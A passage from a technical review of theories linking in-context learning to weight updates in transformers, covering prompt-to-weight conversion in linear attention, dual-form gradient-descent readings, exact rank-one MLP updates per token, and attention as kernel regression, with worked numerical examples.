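Since $M_P$ is the same for every query, one could try to build it into a model permanently. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*. They first showed that changing the existing key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, cannot generally reproduce $M_P$. If all the input vectors are zero, their keys and values are zero whatever $W_K$ and $W_V$ are, but the context still contributes $M_P$. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each attention layer a new parameter, a bias added to the sum of outer products, and set it to $M_P$.

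In the simplest case, the new parameter acts like a LoRA update that requires no training. It adds $W_O M_P W_Q\,x$ to the layer's attention output, where $x$ is the layer's input and $W_O M_P W_Q$ is a fixed matrix whose rank, for each head, is at most the number of context tokens.

Many linear-attention models also apply a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to queries and keys, and divide by the total weight. The context then needs two stored objects, a matrix $M_P = \sum_{j\in P} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^\top$ and a vector $z_P = \sum_{j\in P}\phi(k_j)$:

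$$o = \frac{(M_X + M_P)\,\phi(q)}{(z_X + z_P)\cdot\phi(q)}$$

Both objects are the same for every query, but the division brings back the gate, which is now $z_P\cdot\phi(q)$ divided by the whole denominator.

The conversion extends from one layer to a whole model. The procedure runs the context through the model once and saves the two objects at each attention layer. At the first layer, the biases give the input tokens the same attention outputs as the context did. The other components process each token separately, so the second layer receives the same hidden states as in the prompted run, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. The conversion also covers relay, the indirect route.

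Three conditions make this possible. The model must read left to right, so that a prompt can act as a prefix. The denominator must split into a context part and an input part, as it does in most linear-attention designs. Position encoding should be relative, though a model with absolute positions only needs an extra correction. For rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, the conversion places the context tokens at positions just before the start of the input.

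Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of prompted and converted models at five sizes. The relative difference was between 0.0000003 and 0.000004, which is rounding error. They also trained a 12-layer model on sequences of letters that included five trigger letters. Each trigger is always followed by the same letter within a sequence, but that letter varies between sequences. The model predicted the letter after a trigger with 99.95% accuracy when it had the context and 2.23% when it did not. After conversion, it reached 99.95% without the context.

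This is a fixed replacement, because one set of weights reproduces the context's effect on every later token. However, it depends on linear attention. For GPT-2, which uses softmax, Chen and colleagues had to approximate the exponential with a finite $\phi$. Deleting the context changed the model's output scores by 16.56%, and adding the converted biases reduced the difference only to 9.17%, more than half of the original. In one example, the context said that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. Given "He is the CEO of", the converted model continued with "Microsoft", while the unconverted model without the context named a cryptocurrency exchange. So the biases can carry some of a prompt's content in a softmax model.

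### Running the dual form backwards

The dual form starts from gradient descent and arrives at attention. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, went in the opposite direction. Let $X'$ hold the vectors of the worked examples in a prompt and $X$ those of the current question. Dai and colleagues removed the softmax and the scaling factor "for ease of qualitative analysis", which leaves

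$$o \approx \underbrace{W_V X\,(W_K X)^\top}_{W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}}\, q \;+\; \underbrace{W_V X'\,(W_K X')^\top}_{\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}}\, q = (W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q$$

ZSL stands for zero-shot learning, the case without examples. The formula looks like that of a trained layer, with an initial matrix plus an update made of outer products. Dai and colleagues call the examples' value vectors "meta-gradients", by analogy with the error signals in the dual form, and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

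The algebra is correct once the softmax is removed. But $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ is the matrix $M_X$ from above, which the model builds from the current question and is not a stored parameter. It changes with each question and with each further token of the same question, whereas fine-tuning starts from the same $W_0$ for every input.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, use a version in which the initial matrix comes from the last token of the question alone. They acknowledge that even this matrix shifts slightly with the example in the prompt, because the token's hidden state already contains some information from it. Their method runs the model once per example, averages the attention outputs at one layer, and inserts the average into a run without examples. With Llama-2-7B, this raised the average score on a textual inference task from 53.0 to 65.2, and on a news classification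 task from 28.7 to 29.3. Averaging can therefore help, but this is weak evidence that the outputs contain gradients, because one can average activations whatever they represent.

Removing the softmax also changes the computation considerably. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, deleting the first token raised the weights of the other two. In the linear version, the weights are the scores themselves, so deleting the first token leaves the other two weights unchanged. A negative score would subtract a token's value. The GPT models that Dai and colleagues set out to explain use softmax, so the formula only approximates what those models compute, and how closely is unknown.

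The word "gradient" needs the most care. In the dual form, the error signal comes from a loss, which in supervised training compares a prediction with a correct answer. The value vector $W_V x'_i$ that takes its place in attention is only a projection of a token's hidden state. Irie and Gershman list the per-token loss that would make it a gradient in plain linear attention, $-v^\top W k$. This loss has no minimum, since it keeps falling as the output $Wk$ grows in the direction of $v$.

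The regression example shows the difference. With the labels as values, the inner-product loss is $-(3W + 12W) = -15W$, which has a slope of $-15$ everywhere. The squared error has a slope of $-15 + 5W$. At $W = 0$ the two slopes are equal, so the first step is the same, but later steps are not:

| Steps of size 0.1 | Weight, squared error | Prediction at 3 | Weight, inner-product loss | Prediction at 3 |
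|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 7.875 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.8125 | 8.4375 | 6 | 18 |

Gradient descent on the squared error leads to the correct weight of 3, while on the inner-product loss it passes through 3 by coincidence and keeps going. A single layer that starts from zero takes only the first step, which is the same for both losses, so we can't tell from its output which one it follows. For the next layer to keep reducing the squared error, its values would have to be the remaining errors, which depend on the current predictions. Some toy models learn weights that do this, but the algebra alone does not show that a pretrained model does. Dai and colleagues' comparison with real fine-tuning is separate evidence.

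Even a layer that takes gradient steps may not work by reducing its loss. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) studies layers that contain a small network and train it to map each key to its value as the model reads. If the small network ends in a linear layer without a bias, the procedure can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. Liu and colleagues also retrained the models from scratch with the sign of the inner gradient steps reversed, so that each step made the fit worse. With this change, a language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%. The surrounding weights had learned to compensate for the sign. In already trained models, taking extra inner steps lowered the inner loss but hurt performance.

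### Putting the softmax back

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, extend the dual form to softmax attention. Their starting point is that a function $\phi$ exists with $e^{k\cdot q} = \phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$ exactly. For one-dimensional keys and queries, the power series of the exponential gives it directly:

$$\phi(x) = \Big(1,\; x,\; \frac{x^2}{\sqrt{2!}},\; \frac{x^3}{\sqrt{3!}},\; \dots\Big)$$

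Softmax attention is then linear attention on the transformed keys and queries, divided by a total $D$. Ren and Liu define a separate "dual model" $f(x) = W\phi(x)$ and train it for one step on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_{i\in P} v_i^\top\, W\phi(k_i)$$

The gradient step adds $\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i\in P} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$ to the dual model's weights. If the initial weights are the same sum taken over the input tokens, the updated dual model maps $q$ to exactly the attention layer's output. The proof does not assume special weights or tasks. Ren and Liu state that the gradient step happens in the dual model, not in the transformer's own weights.

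However, the dual model changes with the query. $D$ is the total attention mass $Z_P + Z_X$ from the previous section, so it is constant only for a fixed query, although Ren and Liu call it a constant. In the one-token example from that section, the three queries give totals of 4, 2 and 4/3. Each query needs its own initial weights and its own loss, so the theorem gives a single-token match. Keeping the denominator separate, as Chen and colleagues do, would give a matrix and a vector that work for every query, but for exact softmax both would have infinitely many entries.

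In their experiments, Ren and Liu used 1,200 random features to approximate $\phi$ for 12-dimensional tokens. The dual model matched the attention layer, but the layer itself used these features instead of the exact exponential. The theory also leaves out residual connections and layer normalization. An extension adds the MLP by fixing which of its units are active, but which units are active also depends on the query.

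The loss is again an inner product without a minimum. Ren and Liu point out that $W$ could grow forever, and they tried a modified attention layer that corresponds to penalizing large weights. On linear regression, the penalty made the final result worse, and reversing its sign sped up training. On an exponential regression task, the penalty helped. Improving the implied loss therefore did not reliably improve the layer.

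The algebra also doesn't determine which tokens supply the initial weights and which supply the update. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) starts from Ren and Liu's identity and swaps the roles, so that the worked examples set the initial weights and the question's tokens provide the gradient step. Both versions give the same output because they add the same two terms. The paper also treats $1/D$ as proportional to a learning rate, so the size of the supposed training step depends on the query.

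## Exact algebra: the context as a rank-one change to the next layer

The identities so far rewrite attention, and only linear attention gives a matrix that someone could store. Dherin and colleagues left the attention layer as it is and moved the context's effect into the weights of the MLP that follows it. Their formula holds for softmax attention, for trained and untrained weights, and for any prompt, but each weight change works for only one query token.

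### The theorem and its proof

In a simplified block with no residual connection or normalization, the MLP multiplies the attention output by its first weight matrix $W$, adds a bias $b$ and passes the result through its remaining layers, written $F$. For one query token, the attention output is $a$ without the context and $a+\delta$ with it, where $\delta$ is the context shift. The block therefore outputs $F(Wa + b)$ without the context and $F(W(a+\delta) + b)$ with it.

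The theorem states that if $a$ is not zero, the block without the context gives the same output as the original block with it, once $W$ has changed by

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

The proof is one line of multiplication. Since $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$,

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta\,\frac{a^\top a}{\|a\|^2} = W(a + \delta)$$

From this point on, the MLP's values are the same as in the prompted run, so its output is the same. The change is a rank-one update because it is the outer product of a column, $W\delta$, and a row, $a^\top$.

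The proof uses attention only through the two vectors $a$ and $a + \delta$, so it also works for a recurrent network or any other layer that can process a token with or without a context. It also works if we delete only part of the context. Then $a$ is the attention output with the remaining part, and $\delta$ is the difference that the deleted part makes.

In the earlier example with a single prefix token, the head's output without the prefix was $(4,0)$ for every query. Let $W$ be the identity matrix. For the query $(1,0)$ the shift was $(-3,3)$, so

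$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding this to the identity and multiplying by $(4,0)$ gives $(1,3)$, which is the head's output with the prefix. For the query $(0,1)$ the shift was $(-2,2)$, so the update has rows $(-0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$. The result is $(2,2)$, which again matches the head's output with the prefix.

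No single matrix can match the prompted run for both queries, because they give the MLP the same input, $(4,0)$, but require different outputs, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$. However, the example leaves out the residual connection, which would make the two inputs differ.

### Why this is the smallest change

Any matrix $M$ with $Ma = W\delta$ would have the same effect for this query token. Dherin and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers to prove that theirs is the unique matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The result can also be derived row by row. The condition fixes the dot product of each row of $M$ with $a$, which determines the part of the row that lies along $a$. Any part perpendicular to $a$ makes the row longer without changing the dot product. Each row of the smallest matrix is therefore a multiple of $a^\top$, and the condition determines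 which multiple.

For the same reason, the update does not affect inputs perpendicular to $a$. If $a^\top u = 0$, then $\Delta W u = 0$ and $(W + \Delta W)u = Wu$. In the example, both updates leave the second column of the identity matrix unchanged, so the MLP processes the input $(0,1)$ as before. Dherin and colleagues call the update "conservative", but this holds only for exactly perpendicular inputs. The component of $(2,2)$ along $(4,0)$ is half as long as $(4,0)$, so the update for the query $(1,0)$ changes its result by $(-1.5, 1.5)$, half the change for $(4,0)$. Leaving the update in place would alter the processing of every later token whose vector had some component along $a$.

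The norm of the update is $\|W\delta\|/\|a\|$, so it grows as $a$, the attention output without the context, gets smaller. If $a$ is zero, no change to $W$ has any effect.

Without the requirement of smallest norm, there is a whole family of rank-one updates. Dherin and colleagues show that they all have the form

$$\frac{(W\delta)\,w^\top}{w\cdot a}$$

where $w$ can be any vector that is not perpendicular to $a$. For the query $(1,0)$, choosing $w = (1,1)$ gives an update with rows $(-0.75, -0.75)$ and $(0.75, 0.75)$. It also turns $(4,0)$ into $(1,3)$, but its norm is 1.5 instead of 1.06, and it changes what happens to $(0,1)$. So the prompt determines the column of the update, up to scale, while the row is a matter of choice. Smallest norm is a sensible convention, but the equality of outputs does not single it out.

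A different kind of solution comes from removing the context one token at a time. Delete the first context token, adjust $W$ to compensate, delete the second, adjust again, and so on. Let $a_i$ be the attention output with only the tokens after the $i$-th, and $\delta_i$ the shift from restoring the $i$-th. After $n$ tokens, the weight matrix is

$$W_n = W\,(I + B_1)(I + B_2)\cdots(I + B_n), \qquad B_i = \frac{\delta_i\,a_i^\top}{\|a_i\|^2}$$

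Take the example with two prefix tokens and the query $(1,0)$, where the head's output with the whole prefix was $(0.8, 1.6)$. The two methods give

$$\text{one step: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{token by token: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices send $(4,0)$ to $(0.8, 1.6)$, but they send $(0,1)$ to different places. The total change in the token-by-token version has rank two. Dherin and colleagues hope that such products could become the basis of a theory of prompts, in which each piece of text corresponds to a matrix and joining texts corresponds to multiplying matrices. One difficulty is that each $B_i$ depends on the query token and on all the context tokens after it, so a given sentence has no matrix of its own. (A related sequence of updates, which always starts from the original $W$, has the form of gradient descent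 steps; the section on toy models examines it.)

### Why the residual connection needs a bias

Ignoring normalization for now, the MLP in a real block takes as input $u = h + a$, the sum of the token's hidden state and the attention output, and the block then adds the MLP's output to $u$. The context changes this sum to $u + \delta$. The theorem applies with $u$ in place of $a$, so a rank-one update with the row $u^\top$ makes the MLP compute what it would have computed with the context.

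But the residual connection also carries $u$ around the MLP, and this copy still lacks the shift. After the change to $W$, the block's output is therefore wrong by exactly $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ to the output bias $b_2$ corrects it:

$$u + \mathrm{MLP}_{W+\Delta W}(u) + \delta = (u + \delta) + \mathrm{MLP}_{W}(u + \delta)$$

Suppose that in the one-token example each token's hidden state equals its query vector. For the query $(1,0)$, $u$ is $(5,0)$ without the prefix and $(2,3)$ with it. After the weight change, the MLP gives the output it would have given for $(2,3)$ with the original weights, but the block adds that output to $(5,0)$ instead of $(2,3)$. The bias change, $(-3,3)$, makes up the difference.

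The two queries now give the MLP different inputs, $(5,0)$ and $(4,1)$, but one matrix can produce both required shifts. With rows $(-0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.6, -0.4)$, it sends $(5,0)$ to $(-3,3)$ and $(4,1)$ to $(-2,2)$. It fails for the third query, $(-1,0)$, where the input is $(3,0)$ and the matrix gives $(-1.8, 1.8)$ instead of $(-1,1)$. In $d$ dimensions, one matrix can always produce the required shifts for up to $d$ query tokens if their input vectors are linearly independent. Otherwise, it can do so only if the shifts are consistent with a single linear map. A single bias cannot handle even the first two queries, because it would have to be $(-3,3)$ for one and $(-2,2)$ for the other.

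In a block with a residual connection, a rank-one weight change and a change to $b_2$ together replace the context exactly. The change to $b_2$ acts as a steering vector on the hidden state, and both changes are calculated for one query token.

### Normalization and other token positions

Dherin and colleagues prove the version with residual connections for blocks that normalize after each addition, as the 2017 transformer does. Most current models normalize before each component. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to this design. Write $u$ and $u_C$ for the residual stream just before the MLP, without and with the context, and $z$ and $z_C$ for the same vectors after normalization. The updates are

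$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{W_1 (z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \Delta b_2 = u_C - u$$

The weight change now compensates for the context's effect on the normalized stream, which the MLP reads, while the bias change compensates for its effect on the original stream, which the residual connection carries. If a context only doubled the length of $u$, normalization would remove the difference, so the weight change would be zero and the bias change would account for the context's entire effect.

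Innocenti and Achour also let the target be any token of the prompted text, not just the last. The run without the context still contains only the query token, and the update makes its output equal to that of the chosen token. The vectors being matched then differ both because of the context and because they belong to different tokens. For example, the right update could make a block that reads the last word of a question produce the output for the first word of the prompt. The formula works for any two vectors, regardless of why they differ, as long as the starting vector is nonzero.

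Within one block, all these updates share the row vector $z^\top$. Innocenti and Achour stack them into one tall matrix and point out that it still has rank one. Each token position uses its own slice of that matrix, so the update is not shared across positions.

### Blocks without an output bias

Llama, Gemma and many other recent models have no $b_2$, so the missing shift has to go somewhere else. Goldwaser and colleagues worked this out first for Gemma. Its MLP multiplies the input by two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and combines the results. It then applies a third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, normalizes, and multiplies each entry by a learned scale $m$. Write $y$ for the normalized vector before the scale. The block's output is

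$$u + m \odot y$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Rank-one updates to $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, of the same form as $\Delta W_1$ above, make $y$ equal to its value in the prompted run. The scale then has to supply the shift $u_C - u$, so each entry changes by

$$\Delta m_i = \frac{(u_C - u)_i}{y_i}$$

This is exact as long as no entry of $y$ is zero, but small entries require large changes in scale, which amplify rounding error. If the shift in one entry is 3 and $y_i$ is 0.001, the scale has to change by 3,000, which multiplies any rounding error in $y_i$ by about 3,000.

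Goldwaser and colleagues then generalized the argument with two definitions. A function is input-controllable if, for any change in its input, some change in its parameters has the same effect on its output. It is output-controllable if, for a fixed input, some change in its parameters adds any desired vector to its output. A block of the form $u + g(f(u))$, where $f$ is the inner part of the MLP and $g$ is the last step, has an exact update if $f$ is input-controllable and $g$ is output-controllable. The proof repeats the two repairs above, first changing $f$ so that it gives its prompted value, then changing $g$ so that it adds the shift missing from the residual stream.

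Any MLP that begins by multiplying a nonzero input by one or more weight matrices is input-controllable, because each matrix can take its own rank-one update. Output controllability depends on the last step:

| Last step of the MLP | Change that adds the shift $\delta$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a bias | add $\delta$ to the bias | GPT-2 |
| Multiplying $y$ by a weight matrix | add $\delta y^\top/\lVert y\rVert^2$ to the matrix | Llama |
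| Scaling $y$ entry by entry | add $\delta_i/y_i$ to each scale | Gemma |
| Summing the outputs of several experts | make each active expert's output change by $\delta/S$ | Mixtral |

The last row concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few small MLPs, called experts, for each token, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their outputs. $S$ is the sum of those weights, so changing each expert's output by $\delta/S$ changes the weighted sum by $\delta$. The router also multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, and a rank-one update to that matrix can make it pick the same experts as in the prompted run.

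GPT-J needs only the output change. Its attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so within one block the context does not affect the MLP's input. The MLP still has to add the whole shift in the attention output, although it does not contribute to that shift in the original model.

Goldwaser and colleagues also prove that a design fails if the MLP ends with Gemma's kind of normalization and the scale $m$ cannot be edited. The normalized vector always has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the MLP's output can be no longer than $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest entry of $m$ in absolute value. Two such outputs can differ by at most twice that. Larger weights in earlier layers can make the shift from attention arbitrarily large, so no change to the MLP's other parameters can compensate for a large enough shift.

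With two dimensions and $m = (1,1)$, all possible outputs lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, so two outputs can differ by at most $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. The shift $(-3,3)$ has length 4.24, which is too large. The proof uses large shifts, but with a fixed scale smaller shifts rarely give an exact match either, because adding one to a point on the circle usually leads off it. The shift $(-1,1)$, for example, works for only two points on the circle.

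### From one block to the whole model

A context affects every layer, so a full replacement needs an update in each block. Goldwaser and colleagues compute them in order:

1. Run the model with the context and record the query token's hidden state after every block.
2. Start again with the query token alone. Compute the update that makes the lowest block output the recorded hidden state, and apply it.
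3. Feed that hidden state to the next block, compute its update in the same way, and continue to the top.

The proof is by induction. The token enters the lowest block with the same vector in both runs. If it enters any block with the same vector, that block's update makes the outputs match, so it also enters the next block with the same vector. Dherin and colleagues use the same induction for their blocks.

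Above the lowest layer, each layer's input hidden state already contains the context's influence from the layers below. The update therefore has to supply only the shift that the current layer adds, which one of Heyman and Vandeputte's two subtractions also isolates.

One could also leave the lower layers unchanged. The last block's output alone determines the next-token probabilities, so in exact arithmetic an update to that block could absorb the entire context. In practice, Goldwaser and colleagues found that changing only the last block caused numerical problems, while changing the last few was enough for good accuracy. As they used fewer blocks, the matrix updates got smaller, but with the more stable procedure described below, the changes to the scales grew and were orders of magnitude larger. Starting at an early layer gave the smallest updates overall. Since the updates can be made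 in all the layers or just a few, their location is poor evidence of where the model itself uses the prompt.

### Numerical checks

The proofs guarantee equality in exact arithmetic, so experiments mainly test whether the formulas are correct for the actual architecture and how much rounding error affects the results.

Dherin and colleagues trained a 10-block transformer with 32-dimensional hidden states on linear regression. Each prompt contained 100 examples of an unknown linear function and one new input whose value the model had to predict. They computed the weight and bias updates for all ten blocks and compared the patched model, which saw only the new input, with the original model on the full prompt. Across 100 test tasks, the outputs of each block agreed to about $10^{-6}$.

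Innocenti and Achour did a similar test with five blocks and sequences of 51 tokens. The predicted and actual outputs matched closely at every block, with and without normalization, although the normalized models were harder to train on the task. For a given sequence, the cosine similarities between the updates for different token positions formed much the same pattern in every block. The updates for the last token showed no such consistency when compared across blocks.

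Goldwaser and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot, a haiku about three siblings, and an explanation of computer bugs suited to a medieval peasant. The 4-billion-parameter model also received an image as part of its context. At each step, the updates absorbed the prompt and all the text generated so far, so the patched model read only a single token. When it chose a different token from the original model, it had to continue with the original's choice. The reported percentages are therefore rates of agreement per token, and an early mismatch could not affect later tokens.

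The patched model chose the same token as the original every time with 32-bit numbers (float32), but only 87.5% of the time with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The drop was caused by dividing by $y_i$ in the update to Gemma's scale.

To avoid most of that division, Goldwaser and colleagues let $W_{\text{down}}$ do the bulk of the work. Let $t$ be the vector that the scaled output should equal, namely its prompted value plus the missing shift. They look for the normalized vector $y$ that brings $m \odot y$ as close as possible to $t$. Since the average squared entry of a normalized vector is 1, this is a minimization with one constraint, and its solution is

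$$y_k = \frac{t_k\, m_k}{m_k^2 - \mu}$$

Only one value of $\mu$ below every $m_k^2$ satisfies the constraint, and a simple numerical search finds it. A rank-one update to $W_{\text{down}}$ then produces this $y$, and the scale only has to correct the small remaining error. This procedure raised agreement in bfloat16 to 98%.

Falcon-7B matched the original on every token even in bfloat16, without the special procedure. Its MLP does not end in a normalization with a learned scale, so its update does not require dividing by individual entries. The errors in Gemma therefore came from rounding in that division and are not evidence against the theorem.

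### A new update for every token

Every generated token needs its own set of updates, so a 200-token answer from a model with 30 blocks takes 6,000 block updates. Computing each set also requires a run with the full context, which already computes the output that the updates reproduce. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore present their method as a description of what a context does to each token, not as a way to run models with less compute.

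Of the four meanings of "equivalent", the result is a single-token match. The updates reproduce the whole model's next-token probabilities, whereas the split of the softmax by itself gives only one layer's attention output. The result also covers nearly every common architecture, but it gives no fixed replacement. A later section considers whether it helps to explain in-context learning.

Chen and colleagues showed that changes to the key and value matrices cannot in general store a context. Dherin and colleagues contrast this with their own theorem, arguing that a context can be converted into changes to MLP weights, though this may not be possible for attention weights. The two results concern different problems, because Chen and colleagues wanted one set of weights for every later input, while the MLP update is exact for one query token and has to change for the next.

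Dherin and colleagues also take the update's dependence on the query token as a sign that no fixed weight change can represent a context exactly in a general transformer. The formula alone doesn't prove this, because it gives the smallest update for each query token, and a larger one might work for several tokens at once, as the matrix with rows $(-0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.6, -0.4)$ did for two queries. Ruling out a shared update requires a separate argument, such as showing that two query tokens give the MLP the same input but require different outputs.

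*Transmuting prompts into weights* points out that the updates are impractical to store in this form. It instead fits one fixed vector and one fixed matrix, called a thought patch, to the updates for many tokens, so the result is no longer exact. Tests of thought patches are covered later in this report.

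## Statistical theory: attention as kernel regression

Softmax attention does not collapse into a finite matrix, but statisticians have known its formula since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each proposed a way to predict an answer without fitting a line or any other equation. Take known inputs $k_i$ with known answers $v_i$. For a new input $q$, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts

$$m(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(q, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_j K(q, k_j)}$$

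The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, so the prediction is an average of the known answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. With $K(q,k) = e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_k}}$, this average is exactly the output of a softmax attention head. The keys are the known inputs, the values are the known answers, and the query is the new input.

For a given $q$, the average $m(q)$ that the head outputs is also the constant $c$ that minimizes $\sum_i K(q,k_i)\,\|v_i - c\|^2$, as setting the derivative to zero shows. Unlike the inner-product losses behind the dual form, this loss has a minimum. But each query weights the examples differently, so each query has its own fit.

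Statisticians call such a method nonparametric, because it keeps all the examples instead of reducing them to a fixed number of parameters. A fitted line is parametric: once we know the slope, we can throw the examples away. The two approaches can give very different answers. Take the earlier regression examples, where 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 6. For the query 3, the softmax kernel gives them weights of $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^6 \approx 403.4$, and the average is

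$$\frac{20.1 \times 3 + 403.4 \times 6}{20.1 + 403.4} \approx 5.86$$

The fitted line gives 9. An average with positive weights cannot exceed the largest label, so the output of a single softmax head with these labels as values stays below 6 for every query.

### Where the match is loose

The formula matches exactly, but a head's kernel and "known answers" differ from those in a statistics textbook. One difference shows up in the same example:

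| Query | Fitted line | Average with kernel $e^{qk}$ | Average with Gaussian kernel $e^{-(q-k)^2/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.19 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.64 | 4.87 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.86 | 5.45 |

For the query 1, the softmax average is 5.19, although one of the examples gives the answer there as 3. The dot product of 1 with 2 is larger than the dot product of 1 with itself, so the head treats the wrong example as the more similar one. In general,

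$$e^{q\cdot k} = e^{-\|q-k\|^2/2}\; e^{\|q\|^2/2}\; e^{\|k\|^2/2}$$

The factor with $\|q\|$ cancels in the average, but the factor with $\|k\|$ gives longer keys more weight. If all keys have the same length, that factor cancels too, and softmax attention becomes an average with a Gaussian kernel. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) derives this for unit-length queries and keys. It also shows that kernels that drop to zero at a finite distance correspond to known sparse variants of attention. With such a kernel, the gate could be exactly zero for some queries, which is impossible with softmax.

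A textbook kernel is also symmetric, whereas attention computes queries and keys with different matrices, so token A can be similar to token B without B being similar to A. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, described attention as kernel smoothing and trained transformers with separate or shared matrices to translate German into English and to predict text. With the exponential kernel, sharing the matrix changed the translation score from 33.98 to 33.78 BLEU and the perplexity from 24.10 to 24.01, so the asymmetry made little difference. The choice of kernel mattered more. A Gaussian kernel did about as well as the exponential one, and a squared dot product did worse. With the plain dot product, training did not converge, which Tsai and colleagues attribute to negative weights.

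The kernel also changes with the text. A classical kernel is a fixed function of two inputs, but attention compares hidden states that already contain information from all the preceding text (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Two identical sentences in a prompt can therefore have different keys.

Finally, an attention head averages labels only if earlier layers have put them into the hidden states it reads. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) equates a head's output with the Nadaraya-Watson estimate of a label given an input, but the values in its formula are projections of the inputs, $W_V x_i$, and the labels $y_i$ do not appear. Memory Mosaics, an architecture that Santos and colleagues build on, is designed to avoid this mismatch. It uses the same vector as query and key, and it computes each value partly from the following token, so the value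 contains what the model has to predict.

### One regression problem, several layers

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) treats attention layers as different solutions to the same problem of finding a function $m$ that maps each key so far to its value.

$$\min_{m}\; \frac12 \sum_i \gamma_i\, \|v_i - m(k_i)\|^2$$

A designer chooses the weights $\gamma_i$, the kind of function, and the method of minimization. The two regression examples show how much these choices matter:

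| Layer | Function and method | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | line through the origin, one gradient step of size 1 from zero | 45 |
| Exact least squares | line through the origin, solved exactly | 9 |
| Softmax attention | a constant, with examples weighted by similarity to the query | 5.86 |
| Local linear attention | a line, with examples weighted by similarity to the query | 9 |

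For keys 1 and 2 with values 3 and 6, linear attention stores $3\times1 + 6\times2 = 15$ and uses it as the slope. The exact least-squares solution divides this by the sum of the squared keys, $1 + 4 = 5$, to get 3. For vectors, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix that records how the keys overlap. Linear attention omits this step, so it matches the exact solution only if the keys are mutually perpendicular and have length one. The delta rule gradually reduces the squared error that the exact solution minimizes.

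Local linear attention starts from the softmax average of 5.86 and corrects for the keys lying on average 1.05 below the query. With a slope of 3, the correction adds 3.14, which gives 9. Wang and colleagues consider the direct form of the method too resource-intensive for long texts. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) develops the method as a compromise between linear and softmax attention.

They also ran the layers, without any trained parameters, on an artificial series of 256 vectors whose behavior changed after the first quarter. Linear attention predicted worst. Exact least squares still had a high error after the change because it weighted old pairs as heavily as new ones. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new queries, and the local linear version adapted better still. So keeping the examples has an advantage over reducing them to a single summary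 when different queries need different parts of the context.

However, the two readings sometimes agree. Suppose the context contains infinitely many examples of $y = 3x$, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Weighting each input by $e^{qx}$ moves the mean from 0 to $q$ and leaves the distribution's shape unchanged. The softmax average of $3x$ is therefore $3q$, or 9 for the query 3. The ceiling is gone because some examples have answers far above 9. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, with Gaussian inputs and an unlimited context, softmax and linear attention without value biases make the same predictions. On such data, which is common in toy-model experiments, we can't tell from a good linear prediction whether a head fits a line or averages neighboring examples.

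Like PHBA, the layer in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) combines a fixed-size memory matrix with exact copies of some key-value pairs.

### Gradient descent on a whole function

Several layers can do what one average cannot. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, consider prompts in which each token holds an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$, while the query token's label slot is empty. They choose weights for which each layer updates the prediction $f$ as follows, starting from $f_0 = 0$:

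$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r \sum_i \big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\, K(x, x_i)$$

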